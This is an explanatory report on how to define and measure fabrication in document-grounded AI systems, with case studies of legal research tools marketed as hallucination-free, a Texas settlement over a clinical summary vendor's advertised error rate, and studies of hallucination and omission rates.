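# Measuring the absence of fabrication in document-grounded AI systems

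## What counts as fabrication when an AI answers from documents

A document-grounded AI system is meant to answer questions using only a particular set of documents, such as a company's policies, a hospital's patient records or a library of court decisions. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text plausibly. Language models also produce fluent but unfounded statements, commonly called hallucinations. Sellers of document-grounded systems often claim that tying the model to documents solves this problem, and some claim that their products do not make things up at all. To decide what evidence could support such a claim, we first need to define "making things up" for this kind of system.

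### From question to cited answer

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and a language model writes an answer from the results. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) describe the advantage as being able to answer with the book open instead of closed. If a user asks what year a court decided an obscure case, a model working alone has to rely on what it retained from training and may well get the year wrong. A RAG system looks up the case and adds the record to the model's input along with the question.

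Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the search step converts it into an embedding too and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest. A second model often re-sorts these passages. The best ones go into the prompt, the language model's input text, along with the question and usually an instruction to answer from the passages. The model then writes the answer, and many products attach citations.

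Any of these steps can go wrong, though not every error produces invented content. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by the step that caused them and gives an example of each. In one, a bad split left the sentence that named a travel company's new online booking platform just outside the passage, and the system replied that its material did not specify the platform. That reply was useless but contained nothing invented. In another, an oversized passage mixed so many topics that the model answered a question about how a cleaning company safeguards its assets with material about coping with competition. The documents did not contain an answer to that question.

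When search misses the right passages, the model may make up what is missing. Ranking can also put the wrong passages first. In another example from Leung and colleagues, a system was asked which stock exchange a certain retailer trades on. Passages that merely mentioned New York ranked near the top, and the system answered with the New York Stock Exchange. The correct response would have been an abstention, which means declining to answer because the documents do not contain the answer. Evidence can also be lost at a later stage, and *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists evidence that never reaches the final prompt as a separate failure.

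The model can also fail when writing the answer, even if every earlier step went well. Leung and colleagues show an answer that said a patient had a history of Parkinson's disease, although his hospital record described him as generally healthy before his symptoms began. In another example, the model answered that a company had raised no funds in December 2018, although the passages about the company's year did not mention fundraising. What the model learned in training can also override the passages. *Understanding and Debugging Failures in N-Gram-Based Generative Retrieval* (2026) lists this conflict as a failure, along with citations to documents that do not support the statement or do not exist.

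### Four answers to one question

Suppose an employer's travel policy consists of two lines:

> You can claim up to 40 euros a day for meals on business trips, with receipts. Claims must be sent to the finance office, room 12, within 30 days of your return.

The policy omits the fact that the finance office pays claims on the last Friday of the month, and nobody updated it when the office moved to room 20 in spring. An employee asks the company's assistant how to claim for meals and gets one of these answers.

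| Answer | True? | Supported by the policy? | Fabrication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can claim up to 60 euros a day, with receipts." | No | No | Yes |
| "The finance office pays claims on the last Friday of the month." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Take your claim to the finance office in room 12." | No | Yes | No |
| "You can claim up to 40 euros a day, with receipts." | Yes, but without the deadline or the office | Yes | No |

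Fabrication here means content that an answer presents as based on the documents but that the documents do not support, even if it is true. The 60 euros are the obvious case. The answer about room 12 is false but not fabricated, because the error comes from the policy and is the responsibility of whoever maintains it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) similarly observe in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer can have a correct citation when the cited document contains false information.

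This definition awkwardly counts some true answers as fabrications. If the assistant had answered "room 20", it would have been correct but would have contradicted its only document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has a similar case, in which the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001 and the model correctly answers 1998. Researchers often call agreement with the world factuality and agreement with the source faithfulness, and an answer can have either one without the other.

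Omissions need to be counted separately from fabrications. An employee who is never told about the 30-day deadline may lose the whole claim, which is worse than any harm the sentence about Fridays could cause. A low fabrication rate (the share of statements, answers or documents that contain a fabrication) is not evidence that an assistant's answers are complete, or even that it gives any, since an assistant that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

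Not everyone would count the true sentence about Fridays as a fabrication. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) defined a hallucination as any part of a summary that the input document does not support, but they were willing to accept hallucinations that are factual and improve the summary. One model, for example, added the year 2016 to a summary about a London mayoral election. The year was correct, but the article did not give it. They point out that a good sports report also draws on its writer's knowledge of the game, and they found no consensus among researchers on whether to tolerate such additions.

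For news summaries that seems reasonable. But a document-grounded product is meant to answer from its documents, and its users cannot see which sentences came from them and which from the model's training. An answer from training that gives the right payday at one company will be wrong at the next. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026), written by employees of a vendor of such systems, separates two terms for this reason. A "factual hallucination" is a wrong answer, while a "grounding violation" is an answer without support from the system's documents, whether right or wrong. Fabrication is close to a grounding violation, but a sentence openly marked as general knowledge is not fabrication, because the answer does not present it as resting on the documents.

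### When a passage supports a statement

The idea of support used here goes back to the "attributable to identified sources" framework, which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. In their framework, a passage P supports a statement s if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to P, s".

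A statement has to be understandable before a reader can check it against a passage. For example, "He was 25 years old" is unclear on its own, so the reader uses the conversation to work out that it means George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage gives his date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date, November 1968, but not his age. The passage still supports the statement because the reader can calculate his age from the dates, so support includes what follows from a passage by simple inference.

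It is less clear when an inference from the documents counts as fabrication. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and an answer giving the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. Careful people can disagree about such a case, so any fabrication rate contains some noise, even when people do the judging.

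The instructions to annotators are strict about wording. An output fails if it misleads, leaves out important context or changes even a slight detail. "You get 40 euros a day for meals" would fail against the travel policy because it presents a maximum as a fixed allowance. Omitting "up to" in this way amounts to fabrication because the policy doesn't support the claim that remains, whereas omitting the deadline makes the answer incomplete.

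The test does not measure whether the source is right, which Rashkin and colleagues treat separately as source quality. It also does not measure how the model produced the answer. A model can write a sentence from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call such a citation correct but not faithful.

### What "it does not fabricate" leaves open

Suppose the vendor of the expenses assistant says that the assistant does not fabricate. Nobody can test that claim as it stands. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for such measurements: "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". It also covers how evaluators put each part into practice, including sampling and labelling. For fabrication, evaluators therefore need to specify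 six things: the event, the unit, the target population, the way of drawing the sample, the labeller, and the rate with its confidence.

Fabrication has to be defined first because a vendor can make a claim of no fabrication true by narrowing the definition. If "fabrication" covers only citations to documents that do not exist, an assistant that links every answer to the real travel policy never fabricates, even when it wrongly promises 60 euros. Magesh and colleagues found that sellers of legal research tools used "hallucination" in several such senses.

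The choice of unit can change the fabrication rate tenfold. If a hundred answers contain ten statements each, and ten of the thousand statements are fabricated, the rate per statement is 1 percent. The rate per answer is 10 percent if the ten fabrications are in ten different answers, but 1 percent if they are all in one. Both ways of counting are valid, but a figure is close to meaningless without its unit. These rates also do not reflect how serious a fabrication is, since an invented payday and an invented drug dose each add one to the count. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats the probability of a failure and its expected severity as distinct targets.

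The target population consists of the users, questions, documents and software version to which the rate should apply. A test on short, tidy policies doesn't show how a system will perform on long contracts, and a new version of the model may behave differently on both. *New Report*, from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes a system's accuracy on the fixed questions of a test from its accuracy on all similar questions. Buyers nearly always care about the second, which is more uncertain because the test includes only a selection of those questions.

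How the tester picked the sample matters as much as its size. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a tester who wants to know how often a fault appears in typical use but measures it on prompts that attackers wrote to provoke it. The measured rate will be far too high. A vendor that tests on the questions from its own sales demonstration will probably get a rate that is too low.

A person or a program then has to label each output. People who know the subject are the usual standard, but they are slow and expensive, so testers often use software. A detector is a classifier trained to score whether a source supports a text. An AI judge is a general language model prompted to label answers as supported or not.

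Both make mistakes of two kinds. Sensitivity is the share of real fabrications that the judge or detector flags. Specificity is the share of clean outputs that it leaves unflagged, and the remaining clean outputs are false alarms. A judge with no sensitivity at all passes everything and reports a fabrication rate of zero for any system. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this extreme case to show why raw judge scores mislead. (In their paper the two terms trade places, because they define sensitivity as the share of correct answers that the judge recognises.)

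### Why a clean test is not a rate of zero

Suppose an assistant answers a hundred randomly chosen questions without fabricating, and the labels are right. A perfect system would produce that result, but so would a system that fabricates in one answer out of a thousand, about nine times in ten, so the test cannot distinguish the two. It does rule out high rates, since a system that fabricates in one answer out of ten would almost never answer a hundred questions without fabricating. The tester can report an upper bound, which is the highest true rate compatible with the result at a stated confidence, usually 95 percent. More clean answers lower the bound, but no finite number of them brings it to zero.

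*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons who claimed zero deaths in their series of operations that a complication absent from a series may still happen. For any report of zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions about thoroughness and sample size apply to AI systems, because a test with a lax labeller or a small sample can easily find no fabrication even when the system fabricates.

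Edsger Dijkstra remarked that software testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception for functions that accept only a finite set of inputs, since a tester can try them all. The exception doesn't apply to an assistant that takes questions in free text, because nobody can list everything its users might type.

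A version of the vendor's claim that another tester could refute might read: "When employees of this company ask version 4 of the assistant about the travel policy, at most 1 percent of its answers contain a fabrication, with 95 percent confidence. Two finance clerks read 300 answers to randomly selected questions from October and found no fabrications." The 1 percent limit holds only if the clerks didn't miss any.

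## Legal research tools sold as "hallucination-free"

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. In late 2023 and early 2024 both companies launched AI assistants that search their legal collections and write answers with citations. Lawyers already had reason to worry about such tools, because a New York court had sanctioned a lawyer in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

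Magesh and colleagues collected legal research companies' claims that their tools avoided hallucinations or nearly eliminated them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts", because it answers from known sources or not at all. Thomson Reuters said that it avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw", and one of its executives said that retrieval reduced them "to nearly zero".

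None of the companies published clear evidence for its claims, and they did not agree on what counted as a hallucination. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations. Another defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false", which covers far more.

### How the researchers tested the claims

Magesh and colleagues, a team from Stanford and Yale, put the same 202 questions to each product. They preregistered the study on 22 March 2024, depositing the questions in a public archive before running them. This guards against choosing questions afterwards because the products got them wrong. The team had already tried one question by then, about abortion law, and later reworded 15 others, mostly to make clear that a question concerned federal courts. Excluding the reworded questions lowers each product's hallucination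 rate by one to four percentage points.

Eighty questions covered general legal research, including practice questions for the bar exam. Another 70 depended on place or time, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree or rules that had recently changed. Thirty asked for simple facts, like the year of a decision. The last 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel.

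People with legal training labelled every answer by hand. They first judged correctness, and a single false statement made an answer incorrect even if it hardly mattered to the question. They then judged whether the citations in correct answers supported what the answers said, which the study calls groundedness. Suppose a tool correctly answers that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage. The answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that established the right, misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

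A response counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was ungrounded or the tool declined to answer. All other responses counted as accurate.

This definition includes some errors that are not fabrications and leaves out some fabrications. Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis assistant, once gave a standard for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It had taken the standard from a real case that described the old law. The study rightly counted the answer because it was wrong, but the error is more like the outdated room number in the travel policy than an invention. By contrast, the study counted a true statement with no citation only as incomplete, even if nothing in the retrieved documents supported it. The percentages below therefore include many fabrications but are not fabrication rates.

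The broader definition is arguably more useful for lawyers. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases the simplest failure and argues that testers should check whether an authority supports a statement, given the jurisdiction, the date and the authority's current status.

To check the labels, a fourth person relabelled a random sample of 48 answers, working only from the written instructions. The two sets of labels agreed in 85.4 percent of cases, or 41 of 48. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

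κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The study reports a kappa of 0.77, which is good for such difficult material, but two careful people still disagreed on one answer in seven. Together, these figures imply a chance agreement of about 37 percent. With this much disagreement over labels, a gap of two or three points between products would mean little. The team later rechecked every answer it had labelled as hallucinated, and the results barely changed.

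### What they found

The team tested three commercial tools and GPT-4, a general model that answered without any documents.

| Product | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 34 (17%) | 37 (18%) | 131 (65%) |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 66 (33%) | 51 (25%) | 85 (42%) |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 34 (17%) | 128 (63%) | 40 (20%) |
| GPT-4, without documents | 87 (43%) | 17 (8%) | 98 (49%) |

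All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. The comparison may somewhat overstate their advantage, because the team instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it guess more often.

With 202 questions, chance has a visible effect on these figures. For Lexis+ AI, the usual approximation gives:

- rate: 34 / 202 = 0.168
- standard error: √(0.168 × 0.832 / 202) ≈ 0.026
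- 95 percent interval: 0.168 ± 1.96 × 0.026, or about 12 to 22 percent

An exact calculation would hardly change this interval, though it matters more when failures are rare. The same formula gives 26 to 39 percent for Westlaw, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two tools. But the intervals account only for chance in which of many similar questions were drawn. They do not account for labelling errors or the possibility that lawyers ask quite different questions.

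Ask Practical Law AI has the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI because it gave incomplete answers to most questions, either declining to answer or citing nothing. It searches only a collection of practical guides written by Thomson Reuters' lawyers. Excluding incomplete answers, 34 of the remaining 74 were hallucinated, or 46 percent, compared with 21 percent for Lexis+ AI.

Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI 219, so each Westlaw answer had more chances to get something wrong. The effect of length can be large. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems built for research. One of them, based on GPT-5, made about 18 claims in an average answer about European data protection law. Only 1.5 percent of its claims were unsupported or contradicted,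 but 20 percent of its answers contained at least one such claim.

Magesh and colleagues also looked for the causes of hallucinations, and an answer could have more than one. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI. Reasoning errors contributed to 61 percent of those from Westlaw, often when the tool had retrieved a relevant document. One answer from Westlaw's tool correctly cited a real case but said the court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game *Second Life*. The court had only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game, and had not ruled that players held those rights.

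### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's research assistant. When Stanford HAI published its summary, *AI on Trial*, on 23 May 2024, the team had tested only Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4. One of the researchers told LawSites, a legal technology news site, that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool.

Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research in primary law (court decisions and statutes) and would "understandably not perform well" there. The objection had some merit, because the executive's phrase "nearly zero" referred to the Westlaw tool, which the team had not tested. A law firm's knowledge officer also asked the Westlaw tool one of the study's published example questions, which wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, and the tool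 corrected the mistake.

Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the team ran all its questions on the Westlaw tool in late May. The tool hallucinated on a third of them, about twice the rate of the product that Thomson Reuters had said was the wrong one to test. The knowledge officer did get a correct answer, but a single question could not reveal or rule out a failure rate that high.

LexisNexis relied on the wording of its promise. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) described the promise as "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The company's chief product officer told Legal Dive, a news site for company lawyers, that "linked" means a user can open the reference through a hyperlink. If a citation has no link, the company could not validate it.

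On this reading, the claim means only that linked citations lead to documents that exist. It does not cover citations without links or sentences without citations. Most importantly, it does not guarantee that an answer describes the linked case correctly.

In one exchange from the study, a user asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by a different judge. Because the case exists, the citation is "hallucination-free" in the company's sense, even though the answer is useless.

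The study does not refute this narrow promise. It accepts that Lexis+ AI links to real documents, though it mentions one outside report of the tool citing cases from a year that had not yet begun. But the study measured whether answers misstate the law or their sources, so the narrow promise does not rebut its findings. LexisNexis had also told customers that its responses drew on resources that "can be relied upon with confidence", which few lawyers would take to mean only that the links work.

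Both companies also said their internal tests showed lower rates, but they did not publish the data, according to a blog post quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' figures were lower because their questions were easier, because they defined hallucination more narrowly, or because the tools had improved. LexisNexis had released a new version in late April 2024, just after the team finished testing the old one.

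Restricted access makes such disputes hard to settle. LexisNexis prohibits automated queries in its terms of service, so the researchers pasted in every question by hand, which they give as one reason their sample was small. Some newer companies restrict access to their tools even more. Testing also reveals the questions to the vendor, who could then fix those answers without fixing the underlying problem. The team therefore kept a random half of its dataset private for later tests.

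### Hard questions and ordinary use

Magesh and colleagues meant their questions to be challenging, both to cover the situations in which lawyers need research most and to test marketing that made no exception for difficult questions. This is a fair test of the claim that a product does not make things up, because one confirmed failure on a reasonable question refutes that claim. A hard test is also an efficient way to learn how a product fails, since an easy one might have needed thousands of answers to turn up as many errors.

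The study explicitly does not estimate how often a law firm's own lawyers will get a bad answer, and its results cannot establish this because the overall rate depends on the mix of questions. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on none of 20 questions about well-established legal rules, but on 8 of 20 about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another. If these figures held, a firm that asked nine questions of the first type for every one of the second would see a hallucination rate of 4 percent, while a firm with the reverse mix would see 36 percent. These figures are rough, since 20 answers without a hallucination are compatible with a true rate of up to 14 percent.

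Trick questions don't explain the results. The tools handled false premises fairly well, and without those questions the hallucination rate for Lexis+ AI is still 17 percent. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 9 of the 20 questions about well-established rules, which are routine in legal research.

Real users' questions are not always easier, either. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defence lawyers put 100 of their own questions to NotebookLM, Google's tool for querying a set of documents, and found problems in 66 percent of the answers. These problems included missed legal nuance as well as invented citations, so the figure is not comparable with Stanford's. But it does not support the idea that fabrication would disappear with everyday questions.

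Only the vendors know what lawyers actually ask. They could draw a random sample from their logs, remove confidential details and let outsiders grade the answers. This would produce the missing hallucination rate for ordinary use. The rate would need regular updating, because lawyers change what they ask as they learn which answers they can trust.

### Tests since 2024

The products in the study are now more than two years old, and their makers have since replaced or rebuilt them. Yet in June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave the study's range of 17 to 33 percent as the rate at which legal research systems with retrieval hallucinate, as if the rate did not change. Newer tests measure other things.

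The best known is *VLAIR* (2025) by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Large law firms supplied 200 questions that they considered typical of everyday practice, so the test is closer to ordinary use than Stanford's. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT scored between 74 and 78 percent, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69 percent.

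This is good evidence that the tools are useful, but nobody can calculate a fabrication rate from a score of 78 percent. Half of the score was for accuracy, where an answer with minor factual errors could still earn two points out of three. Another 40 percent was for the quality of the sources, and an answer with no citations got the same zero as one whose citations supported nothing.

Vals AI's legal research results do not include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted. Vals AI tests only products whose makers agree, and lets them withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors tend to withdraw after doing badly, the published scores will overstate how well the market as a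 whole performs. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

A second Stanford study, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), did test the two market leaders, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in different American states. It tested the features that the companies sell for comparing the law of all 50 states. Westlaw's tool was right 58 percent of the time and Lexis+ AI 64 percent, while answering "yes" to every question would score 50 percent.

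Westlaw's tool gave 596 wrong "yes" answers, some of which cited statutes on other subjects. For example, it answered that Alaska may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, and cited provisions that give the state no such power. Lexis+ AI gave only 97 wrong "yes" answers, but it missed 71 percent of the laws it should have found, so most of its errors were omissions. Lexis+ AI also changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50.

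These results also call for caution because several of the researchers had helped build STARA, a competing tool that scored highest, at 83 percent. The answer key came from lawyers at the US Department of Labor, who had overlooked many state laws. The team corrected the key only when rescoring STARA, which raised its score to 92 percent. Correcting it for the commercial tools could raise or lower their scores, since a "no" that was marked correct because the key had missed a law would become an error. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that the other tools received.

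Newer models still often choose an answer when none of the ones listed is right. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked them to choose what the cited case had held, with "none of these" as an option. None of the listed holdings was right in 1,670 of the 5,314 items. Six general-purpose generative models, most of them current in 2026, still chose a listed holding in 38 to 86 percent of those 1,670 items. This was a multiple-choice test of models on their own, with little time to reason, so the percentages don't directly measure how legal products perform. But the result suggests why a research tool might cite the nearest wrong case when its search has missed the right one.

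The newer commercial tools have also caused trouble in court. In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently a version from after August 2025. According to LLRX, the brief cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments, and the court held that citing real authorities did not excuse the lawyer.

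None of these tests shows how often the current assistants from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters fabricate when lawyers use them for ordinary research. The 2024 figures are too old, and the companies have not published their own.

### Two thousand court cases and no rate

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in filings. According to Demir, it listed 2,203 matters by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. People often cite such figures as evidence that AI tools are unreliable or getting worse.

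To calculate a rate from the 2,203 bad filings, we would need to know how many filings people prepared with AI, and nobody does. The bad filings would be 2.2 percent of 100,000 but 0.02 percent of ten million. Research that Stanford HAI listed in November 2026 found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection. That suggests the total is large, but the research covers only two counties and does not show which tools people used.

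The numerator is incomplete too. A case enters the database only if someone notices the problem, a court writes about it and Charlotin hears of the decision. He warns, in a description reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. Some cases are also added late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, but Demir's figures imply 939 matters from before 2026. Unless the two counted differently, more than 200 older cases were added after the Bloomberg count.

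For the same reasons, the count cannot show whether the steep rise in 2026 comes from more lawyers using AI, judges becoming more suspicious, or worse tools. It is also not a sound basis for ranking products, since ChatGPT could lead the list simply because more people use it.

The database is much better evidence about the kinds of failure that reach courts. In 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42 percent, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Ensuring that every link leads to a real case would not have prevented those errors. Their true share is probably higher, because a clerk can catch an invented case by looking it up but has to read a real one to find that it was misused.

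## A claimed rate below 1 in 100,000 for hospital summaries

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that reads patients' records and drafts summaries of their condition and treatment. Doctors and nurses use these summaries when they hand patients over to colleagues or plan a discharge. LexisNexis had promised citations free of hallucinations, while Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. Outsiders can test a number more directly than a slogan, but they need to know what it counts, and they need a very large test to confirm a rate this low.

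### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000

The company's earlier figure was much higher. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had drafted more than a million summaries for over 72,000 hospital patients in seven months, with a severe hallucination rate below 0.1 percent. The company guaranteed its low rate by contract, and its chief executive said it was on track for less than one error per million summaries.

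A year later, Pieces was advertising two figures. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* gives them as a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001 percent and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000. These are the same number, since 0.001 percent is 1 in 100,000, but the different units make them look like separate measurements of two grades of error.

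The new rate was also a hundred times lower than the old one. The drop could reflect a real improvement, a narrower definition of "severe", or a mistake with the percent sign, because the 2023 headline gave the rate as "<.001" without one, which means below 1 in 1,000. The company's statements, as the press reported them, do not show which explanation is correct.

They also leave out most of what a tester would need to know, including what counted as a severe hallucination, how many summaries were checked, and by whom. The 2023 announcement attributes the low rate partly to human supervision. The figure could therefore describe either the model's drafts or the summaries after people had corrected them, and those rates could be very different.

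### The agreement with Texas

On 18 September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) accused Pieces of making false and misleading statements about its products. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. The attorney general's office said its investigation had found that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the software's accuracy and safety.

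Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had reported its rate accurately. In a reply reproduced at length in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates within its own severity classification. It added that no industry-wide classification existed for hospital summaries.

That last point has some merit. Two years later, Bednarczyk (2026) and 13 co-authors still described structured methods for assessing the risks of AI-written clinical summaries as limited, and proposed one that scores errors by frequency, severity and ease of detection. But the lack of a common scale makes it more important for a company to publish its own. If Pieces counted very few errors as severe, its rate may have been correct by its own definition but still misled a hospital that took "severe"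 in the ordinary sense. LexisNexis's defence of the word "linked" had the same weakness.

The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, with no fine and no admission of guilt. It runs for five years, though the attorney general can end it after one. If Pieces advertises a metric for its AI products, it must either disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate the figure. Pieces must also tell customers how to use the products and how the products could cause harm.

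These terms are sensible, but they do not specify how many summaries the company or an auditor must check. Neither side published a count of errors, so the settlement does not establish the true rate, or even that it was above 1 in 100,000.

### The evidence that advertising law requires

Texas relied on its own consumer protection law, but a similar duty applies nationwide. The Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation* states that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, and that lacking one is itself an unfair and deceptive practice. An advertiser can therefore break the law with a claim that later turns out to be true, much as the assistant's sentence about payment on Fridays was a fabrication even though it was correct.

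A company that advertises that "tests prove" something must have at least the level of evidence it advertises. An advertisement can also imply a level of evidence, and a figure as precise as 1 per 100,000 arguably implies that somebody measured it. The law firm Kelley Drye's guide, *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, advises that tests should fit the specific claim, that their results should be statistically significant at the 95 percent level, and that health and safety claims generally need stronger support.

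In 2025 the commission applied these principles to Workado, which advertised its tool for recognising AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found the tool only 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text, and that its model was suited only to academic writing. The advertised figure applied to a different target population from the texts customers were checking. The final order of August 2025 bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of such tools without competent and reliable evidence.

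The commission has continued this kind of enforcement despite a change of policy in Washington. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it has cut back on cases about what AI products are capable of, but still pursues companies that make false statements about those capabilities. In July 2026 it also proposed a policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI, but Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the proposal deals with developers who alter their models' outputs to satisfy state laws, not with advertised error rates.

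Nobody has yet settled what counts as good evidence for an AI performance claim, as Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) pointed out after the Workado complaint. For medical summaries, a reasonable starting point is to have clinicians check each sentence against its sources.

### What doctors found in 450 notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, did this on a larger scale than anyone they knew of. They worked for Tortus AI, a company that makes software for writing up medical consultations. GPT-4 wrote the notes, mostly from transcripts of mock appointments with a general practitioner. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, changing the instructions or the sequence of steps between experiments.

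Two doctors checked each note. They marked every sentence that the transcript did not support, which is close to this report's definition of fabrication. They also marked clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that the note left out. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician resolved disagreements.

| Error | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
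|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentence in a note | 12,999 | 191 | 1.47% | 84 |
| Omitted sentence from a transcript | 49,590 | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 |

Omissions were more common than unsupported sentences, but an unsupported sentence was more likely to be major (44 percent against 17 percent). Of the 191 unsupported sentences, 56 negated a clinically relevant fact. Major hallucinations occurred most often in the plan for further treatment, where a colleague might act on them directly. Just over half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem.

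The notes averaged 29 sentences, so the 84 major errors could have affected up to 19 percent of the notes. Even the experiment with the fewest major hallucinations had one in 25 notes, or 4 percent, which is 4,000 times the rate Pieces advertised. The comparison is loose, because Pieces summarised hospital records with different software and may have reserved "severe" for worse errors. GPT-4 is also long out of date. Still, a company that claims an error rate thousands of times lower than a published result should be able to show its evidence.

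The overall rate of 1.47 percent is an average over all the experiments, including some that went badly, so it does not describe any particular product. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list. It produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with nine in an earlier experiment without this step. The average also seems to include 25 notes that clinicians wrote for comparison. Those notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the AI's and fewer omissions, so a rate of zero would be a stricter standard than doctors meet.

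Each experiment used 25 notes, so some of the improvements may be due to chance. Asgari and colleagues report that better instructions cut major hallucinations by 75 percent, from four to one. If each of those five errors was equally likely to occur under either set of instructions, a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5 percent of the time. The team also revised its instructions after seeing the errors that earlier versions caused on the same consultations, so the final versions may do worse on new ones.

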